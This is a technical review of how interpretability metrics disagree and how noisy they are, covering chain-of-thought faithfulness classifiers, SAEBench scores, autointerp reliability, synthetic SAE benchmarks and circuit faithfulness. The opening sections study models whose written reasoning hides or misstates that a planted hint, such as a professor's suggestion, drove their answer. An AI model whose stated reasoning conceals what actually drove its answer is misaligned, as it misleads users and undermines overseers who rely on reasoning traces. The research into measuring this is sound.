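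Published faithfulness rates depend on the classifier used to measure them. *Lie to Me* reports rates from 39.7% to 89.9% across models using Sonnet as the classifier, while its pipeline gives a range of 37.1% to 98.9% on the same traces. The rates also depend on which part of the output researchers examine. A keyword search in that study found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers.

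### Are the gaps differences of construct?

Young argues that the gap between the classifiers reflects a difference between two constructs and is "not measurement error." The pattern search measures mention (whether the reasoning refers to the hint), while Sonnet measures dependence (whether the reasoning presents the hint as a reason for the answer). Young supports this with statistical tests showing that the classifiers' rates differ for every kind of hint by more than chance would allow. These tests rule out random error as the whole explanation, but not bias, since a judge that wrongly rejected many traces would produce the same one-sided pattern.

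If dependence is a stricter version of mention, a trace that presents the hint as a reason must also mention it, so the pipeline should also label faithful nearly every trace that Sonnet does. The table shows this pattern for sycophancy, where the pipeline rejected only 2 of the 1,097 traces that Sonnet accepted. But it rejected 52 of 231 (23%) for consistency and 297 of 1,070 (28%) for metadata.

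Young's metadata example shows what may have happened in some of these cases. A trace describes answer D as most consistent with the "expected format". Sonnet counts this as an indirect reference to the metadata, while the pipeline finds no acknowledgement. Either the pipeline missed a real mention or Sonnet flagged one that wasn't there. Across all hints, only Sonnet classified the trace as faithful in 722 of the 2,768 disagreements (26%), so a difference in strictness can't explain those. It could explain the other 74%, but some of them may also be classifier mistakes.

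The pipeline and Sonnet also use different language models as well as answering different questions, and the pipeline's panel received at most 4,000 characters of each trace. Young could separate these factors by asking one judge, using the same full traces, both whether the reasoning mentions the hint and whether it presents the hint as a reason. If the construct explanation is right, the judge's answers should reproduce most of the gap.

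Young's study has no human labels, which would help to detect mistakes. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) provides a partial substitute by comparing automatic measures with human labels of faithfulness on 633 traces. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a language-model judge scored 0.832 when the model's answer was right but only 0.635 when it was wrong. No other metric did detectably better than chance on wrong answers, including one that removes each reasoning step in turn and averages the change in the model's confidence. Every trace in Young's comparison ends in a wrong answer, so a language-model judge may be unreliable there too, although identifying a planted hint is a narrower task than judging a whole chain of reasoning.

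For sycophancy, Young's explanation fits the data well, and dependence is the construct more relevant to faithfulness. The hint changed the answer, so reasoning that mentions the professor but presents the answer as based only on the chemistry is misleading. For metadata and consistency hints, a substantial part of the disagreement must have another cause.

Sun describes a project called FaithMATE, in which researchers trained models to improve on one faithfulness metric and checked whether their scores on others also improved. Often they did not, even when the metrics all work by damaging the written reasoning. This suggests that the metrics measure different properties, but the training may also have exploited quirks of the target metric without making the reasoning more faithful.

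### Three metrics that agree because they share an intervention

Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, report much closer agreement. They gave 1,347 multiple-choice questions to four models in eight languages and damaged the written reasoning in four ways: keeping only the first third, replacing every character with a dot, replacing one word with its opposite, and paraphrasing most of the text. For each, they compared the model's confidence in its original answer before the change (z) and after it (z′) using three metrics:

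Δp = z − z′

Δlog p = log z − log z′

Φ = 1 if the model now prefers another answer, and 0 if it doesn't

The rank correlation between Δp and Δlog p was between 0.92 and 1.00 for every intervention. The formulas make this almost unavoidable because the models usually assigned their original answers a probability near 1 (the median z was 1.00). When z is 1, Δp equals 1 − z′ and Δlog p equals −log z′. Both increase as z′ falls, so they rank the answers identically, whether or not either measures faithfulness.

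Δp and Δlog p can disagree only when the original confidence varies. If confidence falls from 1.0 to 0.4 for one answer and from 0.5 to 0.05 for another, Δp is larger for the first (0.60 compared with 0.45), but Δlog p is larger for the second (2.30 compared with 0.92). Φ depends on whether the answer changes, so it isn't affected by a fall in confidence that leaves the top answer the same. When the researchers replaced one word with its opposite, Φ correlated with the other two metrics at only 0.48.

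Changing the intervention affected the results more than switching between Δp and Δlog p. On reasoning tasks, Resck and colleagues found that for every tenfold increase in the amount of text available in a language, Δp rose by 0.024 when they cut the reasoning short but fell by 0.013 when they paraphrased it. Both trends were statistically significant. A researcher who only cut the reasoning short would conclude that models depend more on their reasoning in languages with more text, and one who only paraphrased it would conclude the opposite.

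The study's main finding is more robust. Resck and colleagues proposed that models rely more on written reasoning when they can't recall an answer, so a shortage of text in a language should matter more for factual questions than for reasoning tasks. The difference was in the predicted direction in 11 of the 12 combinations of intervention and metric, and statistically significant in seven. Agreement across interventions is better evidence than the near-perfect correlation between Δp and Δlog p, because the interventions could more easily have given different results.

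The same intervention can support opposite conclusions about faithfulness. Earlier researchers paraphrased a model's reasoning to test whether it relies on the exact wording rather than the meaning, so they treated a changed answer as a sign of unfaithfulness. Resck and colleagues treated it as a sign of faithfulness, because their paraphrases altered the reasoning substantially and changed the answer in 16% of cases, twice as often as one-word mistakes did. On factual questions, both interventions changed answers more often in languages with less text. Under the earlier interpretation of paraphrasing, reasoning in those languages would be more faithful when measured with one-word mistakes but less faithful when measured with paraphrases.

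## Repeated runs that show how much of a score is noise

When two metrics disagree about an SAE, either score may have come out high or low by chance. A researcher can check this by scoring the same SAE several times with the same metric. The SAE doesn't change between runs, so any spread in the scores must come from random choices in the metric, such as which texts to sample or which latents to describe. The researcher can then study other sources of variation, for example by retraining the SAE or changing the language model that writes the descriptions.

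### Five runs on one autoencoder

Chanin ran six SAEBench evaluations five times each on a published Gemma-2-2B SAE with about 65,000 latents. To make the runs independent, Chanin gave each one a different random seed and turned off the reuse of stored activations. The table gives the standard deviation of the five scores, in the score's own units and as a percentage of the mean. The last column gives the smallest difference between the scores of two single runs that is unlikely to be noise.

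| Score | Standard deviation | Mean | Deviation as % of mean | Smallest reliable gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.002 | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.001 | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.003 | 0.852 | 0.3% | 0.012 |
| Autointerp | 0.004 | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.009 | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| RAVEL cause | 0.019 | 0.676 | 2.8% | 0.075 |
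| TPP, top-500 | 0.010 | 0.345 | 2.8% | 0.039 |
| SCR, top-10 | 0.008 | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, top-500 | 0.022 | 0.351 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, top-10 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 39% | 0.039 |

Standard deviations given as a percentage of the mean can mislead. TPP has the same standard deviation at top-10 and top-500, but at top-10 it is 39% of the mean because the mean is so close to zero. For accuracy scores, the percentage can look too small, because guessing already gets about 0.5 on balanced data and this raises the mean. Sparse probing with k = 1 beats guessing by 0.222, and its standard deviation is 4% of that margin, about the same percentage as for SCR at top-10.

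RAVEL's disentanglement score varies much less between runs than the two scores it averages. Its cause and isolation scores have standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018. If their errors were independent, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.013, but the actual figure is 0.001. Runs with a high cause score must therefore have had a low isolation score, so the average stayed nearly constant while the balance between changing the target fact and preserving the others varied.

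Chanin repeated the experiment on three more SAEs, for Gemma-2-2B, GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. The probing and autointerp scores again varied least, by 1% of the mean or less. Across the four SAEs, the variation ranged from 14% to 39% for TPP at top-10 and from 3% to 27% for SCR at top-500.

### The smallest gap worth trusting

Suppose a researcher scores SAE A and SAE B once each. If the metric's noise has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the two scores has a variance of 2σ² and a standard deviation of √2 σ. If σ is known exactly, two equally good SAEs would differ by more than 1.96 × √2 σ = 2.77σ only 5% of the time.

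But Chanin had only an estimate, s, from five runs. Five runs can easily underestimate the noise, so the calculation replaces 1.96 with 2.776, the value from the t-distribution for four degrees of freedom:

smallest reliable gap = 2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

For sae-probes at k = 5, this is 3.93 × 0.002, or about 0.008, so a lead of 0.005 means little. It is 0.086 for SCR at top-500 and 0.039 for TPP at top-10, where the SAE's whole score is 0.025.

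At top-10, the Gemma SAE with about 16,000 latents averaged 0.287 on SCR and the one with 65,000 averaged 0.174. This gap of 0.113 is nearly four times the threshold, so a single run of each would almost certainly have put them in the right order. Their TPP averages were 0.037 and 0.025, a gap of 0.012, so single runs could easily have reversed the order.

Averaging several runs of each SAE reduces the threshold. For S runs per SAE, Chanin gives the formula t × s × √(2/S), where t has 2S − 2 degrees of freedom because the researcher now estimates s from both sets of runs. The paper then rounds the result to 1.6s for three runs and 1.0s for five, but the formula gives higher values:

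| Runs per SAE | Value of t | Threshold from the formula | Threshold as printed | Threshold for SCR at top-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.776 | 2.27s | 1.6s | 0.050 |
| 5 | 2.306 | 1.46s | 1.0s | 0.032 |
| 9 | 2.120 | 1.00s | | 0.022 |

The printed value for three runs uses 1.96 instead of t in the formula, which assumes the noise is known exactly. A researcher would need nine runs per SAE, not five, to reach a threshold of 1.0s.

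These thresholds are approximate. With five runs, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, and Chanin found that it varied by up to a factor of two between SAEs. The thresholds also wrongly indicate a difference for one in twenty pairs of equally good SAEs, so a researcher who compares two such SAEs on twenty scores should expect about one false difference. Repeating the measurement is fairly quick, since most of the evaluations take 20 to 40 minutes on one high-end processor, while training one of Chanin's SAEs took 3 to 12 hours.

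### Noise from training

Repeated measurements can show that one SAE scores higher than another, but not that its design is better, because training is random too. To measure the effect of this randomness, Chanin trained each of the four similar Matryoshka variants described earlier from three random seeds and scored each of the twelve resulting SAEs at nine checkpoints. For each metric, Chanin divided the variance of the 108 scores into three parts: differences between the variants' averages, differences between seeds of the same variant, and differences between checkpoints of the same training run.

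The table gives each part as a share of the total for nine of the 34 scores. The last column shows how closely the rankings of the four variants matched across the three seeds.

| Score | Variant | Training seed | Checkpoint | Rank correlation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of live latents | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.22 | +1.00 |
| Squared reconstruction error | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.61 | +1.00 |
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.65 | +0.67 |
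| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.49 | +0.20 |
| Autointerp | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.72 | +0.67 |
| SCR, top-20 | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| TPP, top-10 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.77 | −0.20 |
| SCR, top-10 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.46 | −0.20 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.24 | −0.33 |

Chanin simulated scores that were pure noise to decide which shares were too large to be chance. The variant's share exceeded 0.10 in about 2% of simulations and 0.20 in fewer than one in a thousand. It exceeded 0.20 for only seven of the 34 real scores: the fraction of live latents, three measures of reconstruction, sae-probes at k = 1 and k = 5, and RAVEL disentanglement.

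The simulations treated all 108 scores as independent, which makes this test too easy to pass for metrics that vary a lot between training seeds. Each variant's average covers only three seeds, so even if the four variants were equally good, the variance between their averages would be about a third of the variance between seeds. For SCR at top-20, a third of the seed share is 0.23, more than the variant share of 0.15. RAVEL disentanglement is the most doubtful of the seven for the same reason. Its variant share is about three times what its seed share alone would produce, but with so few seeds, a ratio that large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

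On nine of the 34 scores, including SCR at top-10, TPP at top-10 and sparse probing at k = 1, a different variant came first for each of the three seeds. A researcher who trained each variant once and used one of these scores could have picked any of three winners. But this doesn't show that the nine scores are worse than the rest. Chanin points out that a metric with random results would also produce three different winners 38% of the time, which would be about 13 of 34 such metrics. On another nine scores, the same variant came first for all three seeds, while chance would produce about two such cases.

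Variation between training seeds isn't necessarily a fault in the metric, because three copies of one variant are different SAEs and a good metric should give a better copy a higher score. SCR at top-20 varied much more between copies than between checkpoints of the same copy, so it probably reflected lasting differences between the copies, but the variance shares don't show whether those were differences in quality.

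### Autointerp scores for single latents

An autointerp score for a whole SAE averages the scores of many latents, and researchers also use the individual scores to pick out the most interpretable ones. In their study of autointerp, van der Ben and colleagues tested whether a latent keeps its score when the evaluation changes. They used SAEs for Pythia-160M and for Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, with up to 267 latents per experiment. They changed one thing at a time:

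- **Corpus.** They took passages from the Pile (the SAEs' training data), another collection of web text called C4, Wikipedia or computer code.
- **Draw.** They made five random selections of ten passages from the 100 that activated the latent most.
- **Explainer.** They had either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini write the description.
- **Paraphrase.** They scored the original description and three rewordings on the same passages.

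They summarised the results using the intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within latents)

The variance within latents is how much one latent's score changes across conditions. The ICC therefore estimates reliability. An ICC of 1 means every latent keeps the same score across conditions, and an ICC near 0 means a latent's score in one condition barely predicts its score in another. Estimates can fall slightly below zero. Van der Ben and colleagues call values of 0.75 or higher good and values below 0.5 poor. Each cell gives the result for Pythia, then for Apertus.

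| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Rewording a description had little effect on its simulation and detection scores, so these scores depend on what the description means. Gemini Flash had both reworded and scored the descriptions, which could have inflated the agreement, but with GPT-4o-mini's rewordings the ICC was still 0.80 for simulation and 0.87 for detection. Fuzzing was unreliable even when only the wording changed. Its average score was about 0.55 in most conditions, close to the chance level of 0.5, so there was little real difference between latents for it to measure.

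A low ICC across corpora may not reflect noise, because a latent for legal terms could be easy to describe from court documents and hard to describe from code. However, van der Ben and colleagues found poor agreement even between the Pile and C4, both general web text. Variation between draws is the clearest case of noise, since all five draws come from the same 100 passages.

### A shift that affects every latent

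The ICC for draws mixes changes in individual latents with shifts shared across latents. The average simulation score on Pythia was 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 over the five draws. If each latent had an independent random selection of passages, averages over more than 200 latents should differ by only a few hundredths. The Apertus averages also nearly matched these draw by draw (0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13), so something must have moved all the latents together. Each draw may have used the same random numbers for every latent, and so picked the same positions in each list of 100 passages. Purity shifted in a similar way.

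Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019) warn in *Intraclass correlation* that the one-way ICC is invalid and misleading when there is a systematic error of this kind. Van der Ben and colleagues used the one-way ICC for draws. It counts the shared shift as variation within latents, although a shift that moves every latent equally doesn't change their ranking. A rough correction based on van der Ben and colleagues' published means and standard deviations raises the ICC for simulation and purity to between about 0.01 and 0.12. This is still very poor, so the ranking of latents does change between draws.

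The shift matters more for the study's most striking example. For one latent, all five draws led to nearly identical descriptions of algebraic equations, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The score was within 0.09 of that draw's average for all latents in four of the draws, and 0.46 above it in the other. The average moved by 0.40 between the two extreme draws, so the shared shift accounts for a little under half of the swing. The example does support another of the study's conclusions, that similar descriptions don't guarantee similar scores.

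Detection gives cleaner evidence, because its average scores hardly moved between draws (0.611 to 0.629 on Pythia and 0.599 to 0.604 on Apertus), yet its ICC was only 0.18 on Pythia and 0.07 on Apertus. One reason is that the test is short. Each latent is scored on yes-or-no answers for ten activating and ten random passages, so one changed answer moves its score by 0.05, which is about the standard deviation across latents in each draw (0.05 to 0.06). On average, the top ten latents in one draw included fewer than one of the top ten from another, an overlap at or only slightly above chance. Ties may also have affected which latents made the top ten.

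Averaging more draws would make the scores more reliable. If a single draw has reliability r, the average of m draws has reliability mr / (1 + (m − 1)r), by the Spearman–Brown formula. Reaching a reliability of 0.75 on detection would take about 14 draws per latent on Pythia and about 40 on Apertus.

### Pipeline choices compared with architecture

Van der Ben and colleagues also scored three SAE designs on each model and compared the variance due to design with that due to the four pipeline choices. On Pythia, design accounted for at most 2% of the variance in any score. Draws accounted for 50% of the variance in simulation scores and 63% in purity scores, and corpora accounted for 60% in detection scores. The largest share for design was 15%, in detection scores on Apertus. They conclude that differences between papers' scores may reflect the pipeline rather than the SAEs.

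These percentages don't compare like with like. A latent in one SAE has no counterpart in another, so the study could compare designs only by their overall scores, and the published figures suggest that the design's share reflects differences between three averages. The pipeline shares reflect how much individual latents move. Averages vary far less than individual scores do, so the design was bound to look unimportant. A fairer comparison uses averages for both. These are the gaps between the highest and lowest average on Pythia:

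| Score | Four corpora | Five draws | Three designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.138 | 0.646 | 0.154 |
| Detection | 0.033 | 0.018 | 0.021 |
| Fuzzing | 0.039 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Purity | 0.007 | 0.321 | 0.020 |

The study's conclusion holds for simulation and purity, where the draw matters far more than the design. For detection, the three sources of variation are similar in size on Pythia. On Apertus, the designs' average detection scores ranged from 0.618 to 0.700, while draws differed by only 0.005. A researcher can therefore use detection scores to distinguish some designs if the corpus and models stay the same, but two papers that use different corpora could still report conflicting results.

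### Why a stable average can hide an unstable ranking

Chanin found autointerp to be one of the steadiest scores, while van der Ben and colleagues found it unreliable. The results are compatible because SAEBench reports an average over 1,000 latents. If each latent's score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of 0.05 / √1000, or about 0.0016. Errors in individual scores mostly cancel in the average, but they can still change how latents rank against each other.

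The random choice of latents also adds noise to SAEBench's average. When Chanin scored the same 1,000 latents in every run, the standard deviation fell from 0.004 to 0.002 on the larger Gemma SAE but hardly changed on the smaller one.

Averaging doesn't remove errors that all latents share, such as the shift in simulation scores. Chanin kept the corpus, models and prompts fixed, so the five runs couldn't have revealed such an error. Low noise in those runs supports comparing two SAEs scored with identical settings, but not comparing scores from studies with different settings or choosing the ten best latents from one run.

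### Repeated runs for circuits

The same reasoning applies to circuits, which *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats as estimates. A researcher measures each component's importance on a sample of inputs, averages the results and keeps the components that pass a threshold. A different sample can therefore give a different circuit for the same model, but the paper notes that researchers seldom report how uncertain or stable their circuits are.

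Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, separate three kinds of variation. A circuit may change with a new sample of prompts from the same source, and their search method, CEAP, substantially reduces this variation. Rewording the prompts may also change the circuit. Wu et al. attribute this to the model, which tends to use different circuits for different templates, so averaging over more prompts would hide a real difference. A circuit that is faithful on average may also have extreme scores on individual prompts. They consider this mostly harmless, because the extreme values often come from the definition of the score. A ratio such as F can become huge on a prompt where the full model and the empty circuit have nearly the same margin, because the denominator is then close to zero.

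### Which disagreements noise can explain

Measurement noise can explain a reversal between two metrics if either metric's gap is below its threshold. This is a serious possibility for TPP at small values of top-N, for closely related SAEs, and for rankings of individual latents. On Pythia, the single-draw reliabilities are 0.18 for detection and 0.35 for fuzzing, so even two perfectly valid scores of the same property would correlate at no more than about 0.25 across latents. A low correlation between them is therefore weak evidence that they measure different properties.

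Two research groups that train each design once can end up preferring different designs because of noise in training. That noise can't explain why two metrics disagree about the same trained SAEs, because any effect it had is already in the SAEs that both metrics score.

Neither kind of noise is likely to explain the reversal Baker and Li found between SCR and TPP. Their gaps of 0.082 and 0.085 are more than twice Chanin's top-10 thresholds of 0.031 for SCR and 0.039 for TPP, and their bootstrap had already ruled out the choice of test biographies as the cause. This is only a rough check, because the thresholds come from a different language model and a single value of top-N. Noise is also unlikely to explain patterns that recur across many SAEs, such as the unexpectedly high TPP scores Karvonen and colleagues found when more than 400 latents are active.

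Some reliable metrics also disagree. In the Matryoshka experiment, the variant with one nested dictionary ranked first on the reconstruction measures for all three seeds, while the variant with two ranked first on sae-probes at k = 5 every time. A metric that ranked variants at random would put the same variant first for all three seeds only one time in sixteen. More runs would probably confirm the disagreement, and the researcher would still have to decide which property matters.

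Low noise is no evidence that a metric is valid. On SAEBench's autointerp test, a scorer that always answers "no" would give every SAE nearly the same score on every run, so the metric would look reliable but contain almost no information about the SAEs. The ICC would be low in this case, because it is high only when there are real differences between the objects being scored. But any stable difference would also make it high, such as how often each latent is active, even if that difference is unrelated to interpretability.

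## Tests on models whose right answer is known

Repeated runs can show that two reliable metrics disagree, but not which of them to believe. Researchers can only settle that with test cases whose true quality they already know. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) defined the diagnosticity of a faithfulness metric as the probability that it scores the more faithful of two explanations higher. The paper noted that this is paradoxical, because nobody can guarantee that one explanation is more faithful than another while researchers still disagree about how to measure faithfulness.

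When metrics disagree, a researcher can test them against a known answer by creating a model, a dataset or a pair of explanations with a chosen property. The researcher then runs each metric as usual and checks whether it finds that property.

### An artificial model with 16,384 features

For *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso replaced the language model with a program that generates activations. They chose 16,384 directions in a 768-dimensional space, each representing one feature. That many directions can't all be perpendicular, so the features overlap, which researchers call superposition. The average feature has a similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means parallel.

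To make one activation, the program:

1. decides at random which features are active, with frequencies from 40% of activations down to 0.05%
2. switches off any feature that breaks the rules of the hierarchy
3. gives each remaining feature a strength
4. multiplies each active feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results, plus a constant offset.

About 34 features are active at a time. The hierarchy covers 10,880 features in 128 trees. Each tree has three levels below its root, with four children per parent, which makes 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 features per tree. A feature can be active only if its parent is, and at most one child of each parent can be active at once. If the root were "animal", "dog" and "bird" could be two of its children, and "golden retriever" could be a child of "dog".

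An SAE is trained on these activations without being given the directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because they think SAEs trained on language models are also too small to represent every feature.

### Two scores for the right answer

Even when researchers know all the true features, they can score an SAE against them in more than one way. The direction score, called MCC, pairs each latent's decoder direction with one true direction to maximize the total similarity, then averages the similarities. If the true directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the SAE learned (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), the similarities are 0.8 and 1, and the score is 0.9.

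The firing score, F1, measures whether latents are active at the right times. It is the harmonic mean of precision (how often the feature is present when the latent is active) and recall (how often the latent is active when the feature is present). Suppose a feature is present in 100 activations, and its latent is active in those 100 and in 50 others. Recall is then 1, precision is 0.67 and F1 is 0.8, even if the latent's direction is perfect.

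The two scores also rank SAEs differently. In the audit of SAEBench, Chanin trained SAEs that averaged 15 to 45 active latents. As this average rose, the firing score fell in four of the five designs; in Matryoshka SAEs, it peaked at 25 to 30 active latents. The direction score stayed level or rose slightly. Which SAE is better therefore depends on the score, even in a model whose right answer is known, so some disagreement between metrics would remain even if every metric were perfect.

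Reconstruction quality is a poor proxy for either score. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to reconstruct what the earlier ones missed, reconstructed the activations best but scored poorly on both directions and firing. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs learned to exploit the overlap between features, so they reconstructed the activations even better but recovered the features less well. No SAE design recovered the features fully. The best average firing score was about 0.88, for a Matryoshka SAE, while supervised probes on the same activations averaged 0.974.

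### Sparse probing, TPP and SCR against the true features

Chanin used this artificial model to test three SAEBench metrics on 35 SAEs, one for each combination of five designs and seven sparsity levels. The test also included a perfect SAE, whose latents are exactly the first 4,096 features, so both of its true scores are 1.

The artificial activations have no text, so Chanin rebuilt each metric's tasks from features. Sparse probing had 92 tasks, such as detecting whether feature 1,347 is active. Some tasks combined two or three features, because a concept such as "the letter L" might consist of one feature for the capital and another for the small letter. TPP compared four features with the same parent instead of professions. SCR used pairs of features from different trees, one as the target and the other as the unwanted cue. The test could not include autointerp, which needs real text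 to describe, or RAVEL, which needs a real language model to intervene on.

The table gives the rank correlation of each metric with the two true scores across the 35 trained SAEs. These tasks use only features among the first 4,096.

| Score | Correlation with directions | Correlation with firing |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one feature, k = 1 | +0.70 | +0.31 |
| Sparse probing, one feature, k = 4 | +0.76 | +0.46 |
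| Sparse probing, one feature, k = 16 | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combined features, k = 16 | +0.87 | +0.51 |
| TPP, top-10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, top-100 | +0.46 | −0.57 |
| TPP, top-500 | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, top-10 | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR, top-100 | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| SCR, top-500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

With 35 SAEs, two unrelated scores would have a correlation beyond ±0.34 about one time in twenty. Chanin counts a metric as successful if it tracks either true score, which is generous because each metric has two chances to pass.

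Sparse probing passes the test on directions, even though it never uses the decoder. Like the direction score, it doesn't penalize latents that are active too often. Its weakness is that most scores are close to the maximum. At k = 16, accuracy on single features was above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, while their direction scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. On a task with 3,000 test activations, accuracies of 0.99 and 1 differ by only 30 correct answers. Sparse probing can therefore identify a poor SAE but is less able to distinguish between good ones. The higher correlation for combined features suggests that harder tasks would help.

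TPP at top-10 has no correlation with directions and a strong negative correlation with firing. Sparsity may explain the negative correlation. The firing score mostly falls as more latents become active, so if TPP rises with the number of active latents, the two would correlate negatively. That would also fit the high TPP scores that Karvonen and colleagues found for real SAEs with many active latents. Comparing SAEs with equal numbers of active latents would test this explanation.

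SCR does fairly well at top-10, but its correlation with directions turns negative at larger N. In a sweep over top-N, run partly on a smaller panel of 15 SAEs, the correlation was positive up to top-20. On the full panel it was −0.31 by top-50, and at top-500 the better SAEs tended to get clearly lower scores. Even at top-10, SCR ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

The fixed value of N may be responsible. In the perfect SAE, a single-feature cue has one latent, so ablating the top 10 also removes nine latents that have little to do with the cue. Ablating the top 500 removes an eighth of the dictionary, which may include the target's own latent. If it does, the biased probe loses all of the signal it should be using, because the perfect SAE keeps the target entirely in that latent. An SAE that spreads the target over several latents would keep part of it. If this is right,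 a large N penalises the separation that SCR is supposed to reward. Counting how often the ablated latents include the target's would show whether this explanation is correct.

On this panel, SCR is the better guide to directions at top-10, and TPP is better at top-500. Baker and Li used top-N values from 2 to 20, where these results support SCR's ranking of their two SAEs more than TPP's. The support is weak because their SAEs came from a real language model, and because SCR's top-10 correlation almost vanished in one artificial model with different feature frequencies. Chanin recommends avoiding both metrics, partly because their scores can fall as an SAE trains.

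### Features outside the dictionary

A high correlation could arise for the wrong reason, so Chanin added negative controls, tasks on which a good metric should show no correlation. The SAEs have room for only 4,096 features, and Chanin assumed that they mostly learn the 4,096 most frequent ones. A good metric's scores on tasks built from the other 12,288 features should therefore not depend on how well an SAE has learned the frequent ones.

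| Score | Correlation with directions, features in the dictionary | Correlation with directions, features outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | +0.70 | +0.01 |
| Sparse probing, k = 4 | +0.76 | +0.23 |
| Sparse probing, k = 16 | +0.49 | +0.19 |
| TPP, top-10 | −0.03 | +0.42 |
| TPP, top-100 | +0.46 | +0.75 |
| TPP, top-500 | +0.60 | +0.71 |

Sparse probing on single features gives the expected result here, but TPP tracks SAE quality better on features that the SAEs supposedly lack than on those they have. Chanin suggests that TPP responds to some mixing between the two groups of features. TPP's correlation of +0.60 at top-500 may have the same source, which weakens the case for TPP at that setting too.

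The controls give a less clear result for the firing score. On single features outside the dictionary, sparse probing at k = 4 correlated with the firing score at −0.58, so SAEs whose latents were active at the wrong times tended to do better on probing. Perhaps latents that are active too often pick up traces of features without their own latent. The controls also rely on the assumption about which features each SAE learned. A latent can represent a mixture of frequent and rare features, which makes it unclear which features are in the dictionary.

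SCR has no such control because features outside the dictionary are too rare. The target and the cue in each pair must both be active in at least 100 of the 60,000 activations. Chanin tried joining two of the rare features with "or", but that still didn't produce enough cases. SCR's correlation at top-10 therefore hasn't been put through the check that TPP failed.

### Circuits of equal size

Researchers can also build a model to carry out a specified computation, so the right circuit is known in advance. InterpBench is a set of small transformers made this way. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used ten InterpBench tasks and four tasks on transformers trained in the ordinary way, including the one about Mary and John. For those four, they started from circuits that earlier researchers had worked out by hand.

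They made variants of each of these reference circuits by replacing some components with an equal number of others. The replacements ranged from one component to 75% of the circuit. Keeping the size fixed matters because a larger circuit can score better just by leaving more of the model intact.

They then gave every circuit two scores on separate sets of 100 prompts. Faithfulness measured how close the circuit's output probabilities were to the model's, using KL divergence, which is zero when the two match. Agreement was the share of prompts on which the circuit gave the same answer as the model, right or wrong, except on a task about comparing years, where it was the share of correct answers. For agreement, they always used resampling, which replaces activity outside the circuit with activity from another prompt. For faithfulness, they replaced that activity using resampling, averages or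 zeros. A misranking is a pair of circuits in which the one with the better faithfulness score has lower agreement.

The table covers pairs of variants. The number in brackets is how much agreement is lost on average, in percentage points, by following the faithfulness score in the misranked pairs.

| Task | Misranked with resampling | Misranked with zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 6.1% (2.8) | 19.5% (15.0) |
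| Comparing years | 4.4% (1.2) | 53.4% (25.5) |
| Python documentation | 5.6% (1.5) | 18.6% (5.5) |
| Acronyms | 7.8% (4.0) | 33.8% (25.5) |
| InterpBench task 25 | 16.3% (2.4) | 48.1% (44.2) |
| InterpBench task 93 | 1.2% (1.7) | 70.1% (54.9) |

Many of the resampling errors are close to ties. Their median loss on the four ordinary tasks was one percentage point, or one prompt in a hundred, so a different set of prompts could have reversed some of them. But 333 of the 2,879 errors had a loss of five points or more.

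Ablating with zeros produces much larger errors, but they are harder to interpret. Agreement uses resampling, so a faithfulness score based on zeros differs from it in ablation method as well as in what it measures, and a disagreement between the two methods doesn't by itself show which is at fault. The InterpBench references help because they are the mechanisms the builders put in. With resampling, faithfulness preferred a worse-behaving variant to the known mechanism in at most 9.3% of comparisons on any task, and the average loss in agreement never exceeded 0.34 points. With zeros, the rate reached 77.2% on one task. On task 93 it was 71.7%, and the variants that faithfulness preferred agreed with the model 61 points less often than the known mechanism did. On such tasks, the fault lies with ablation by zeros.

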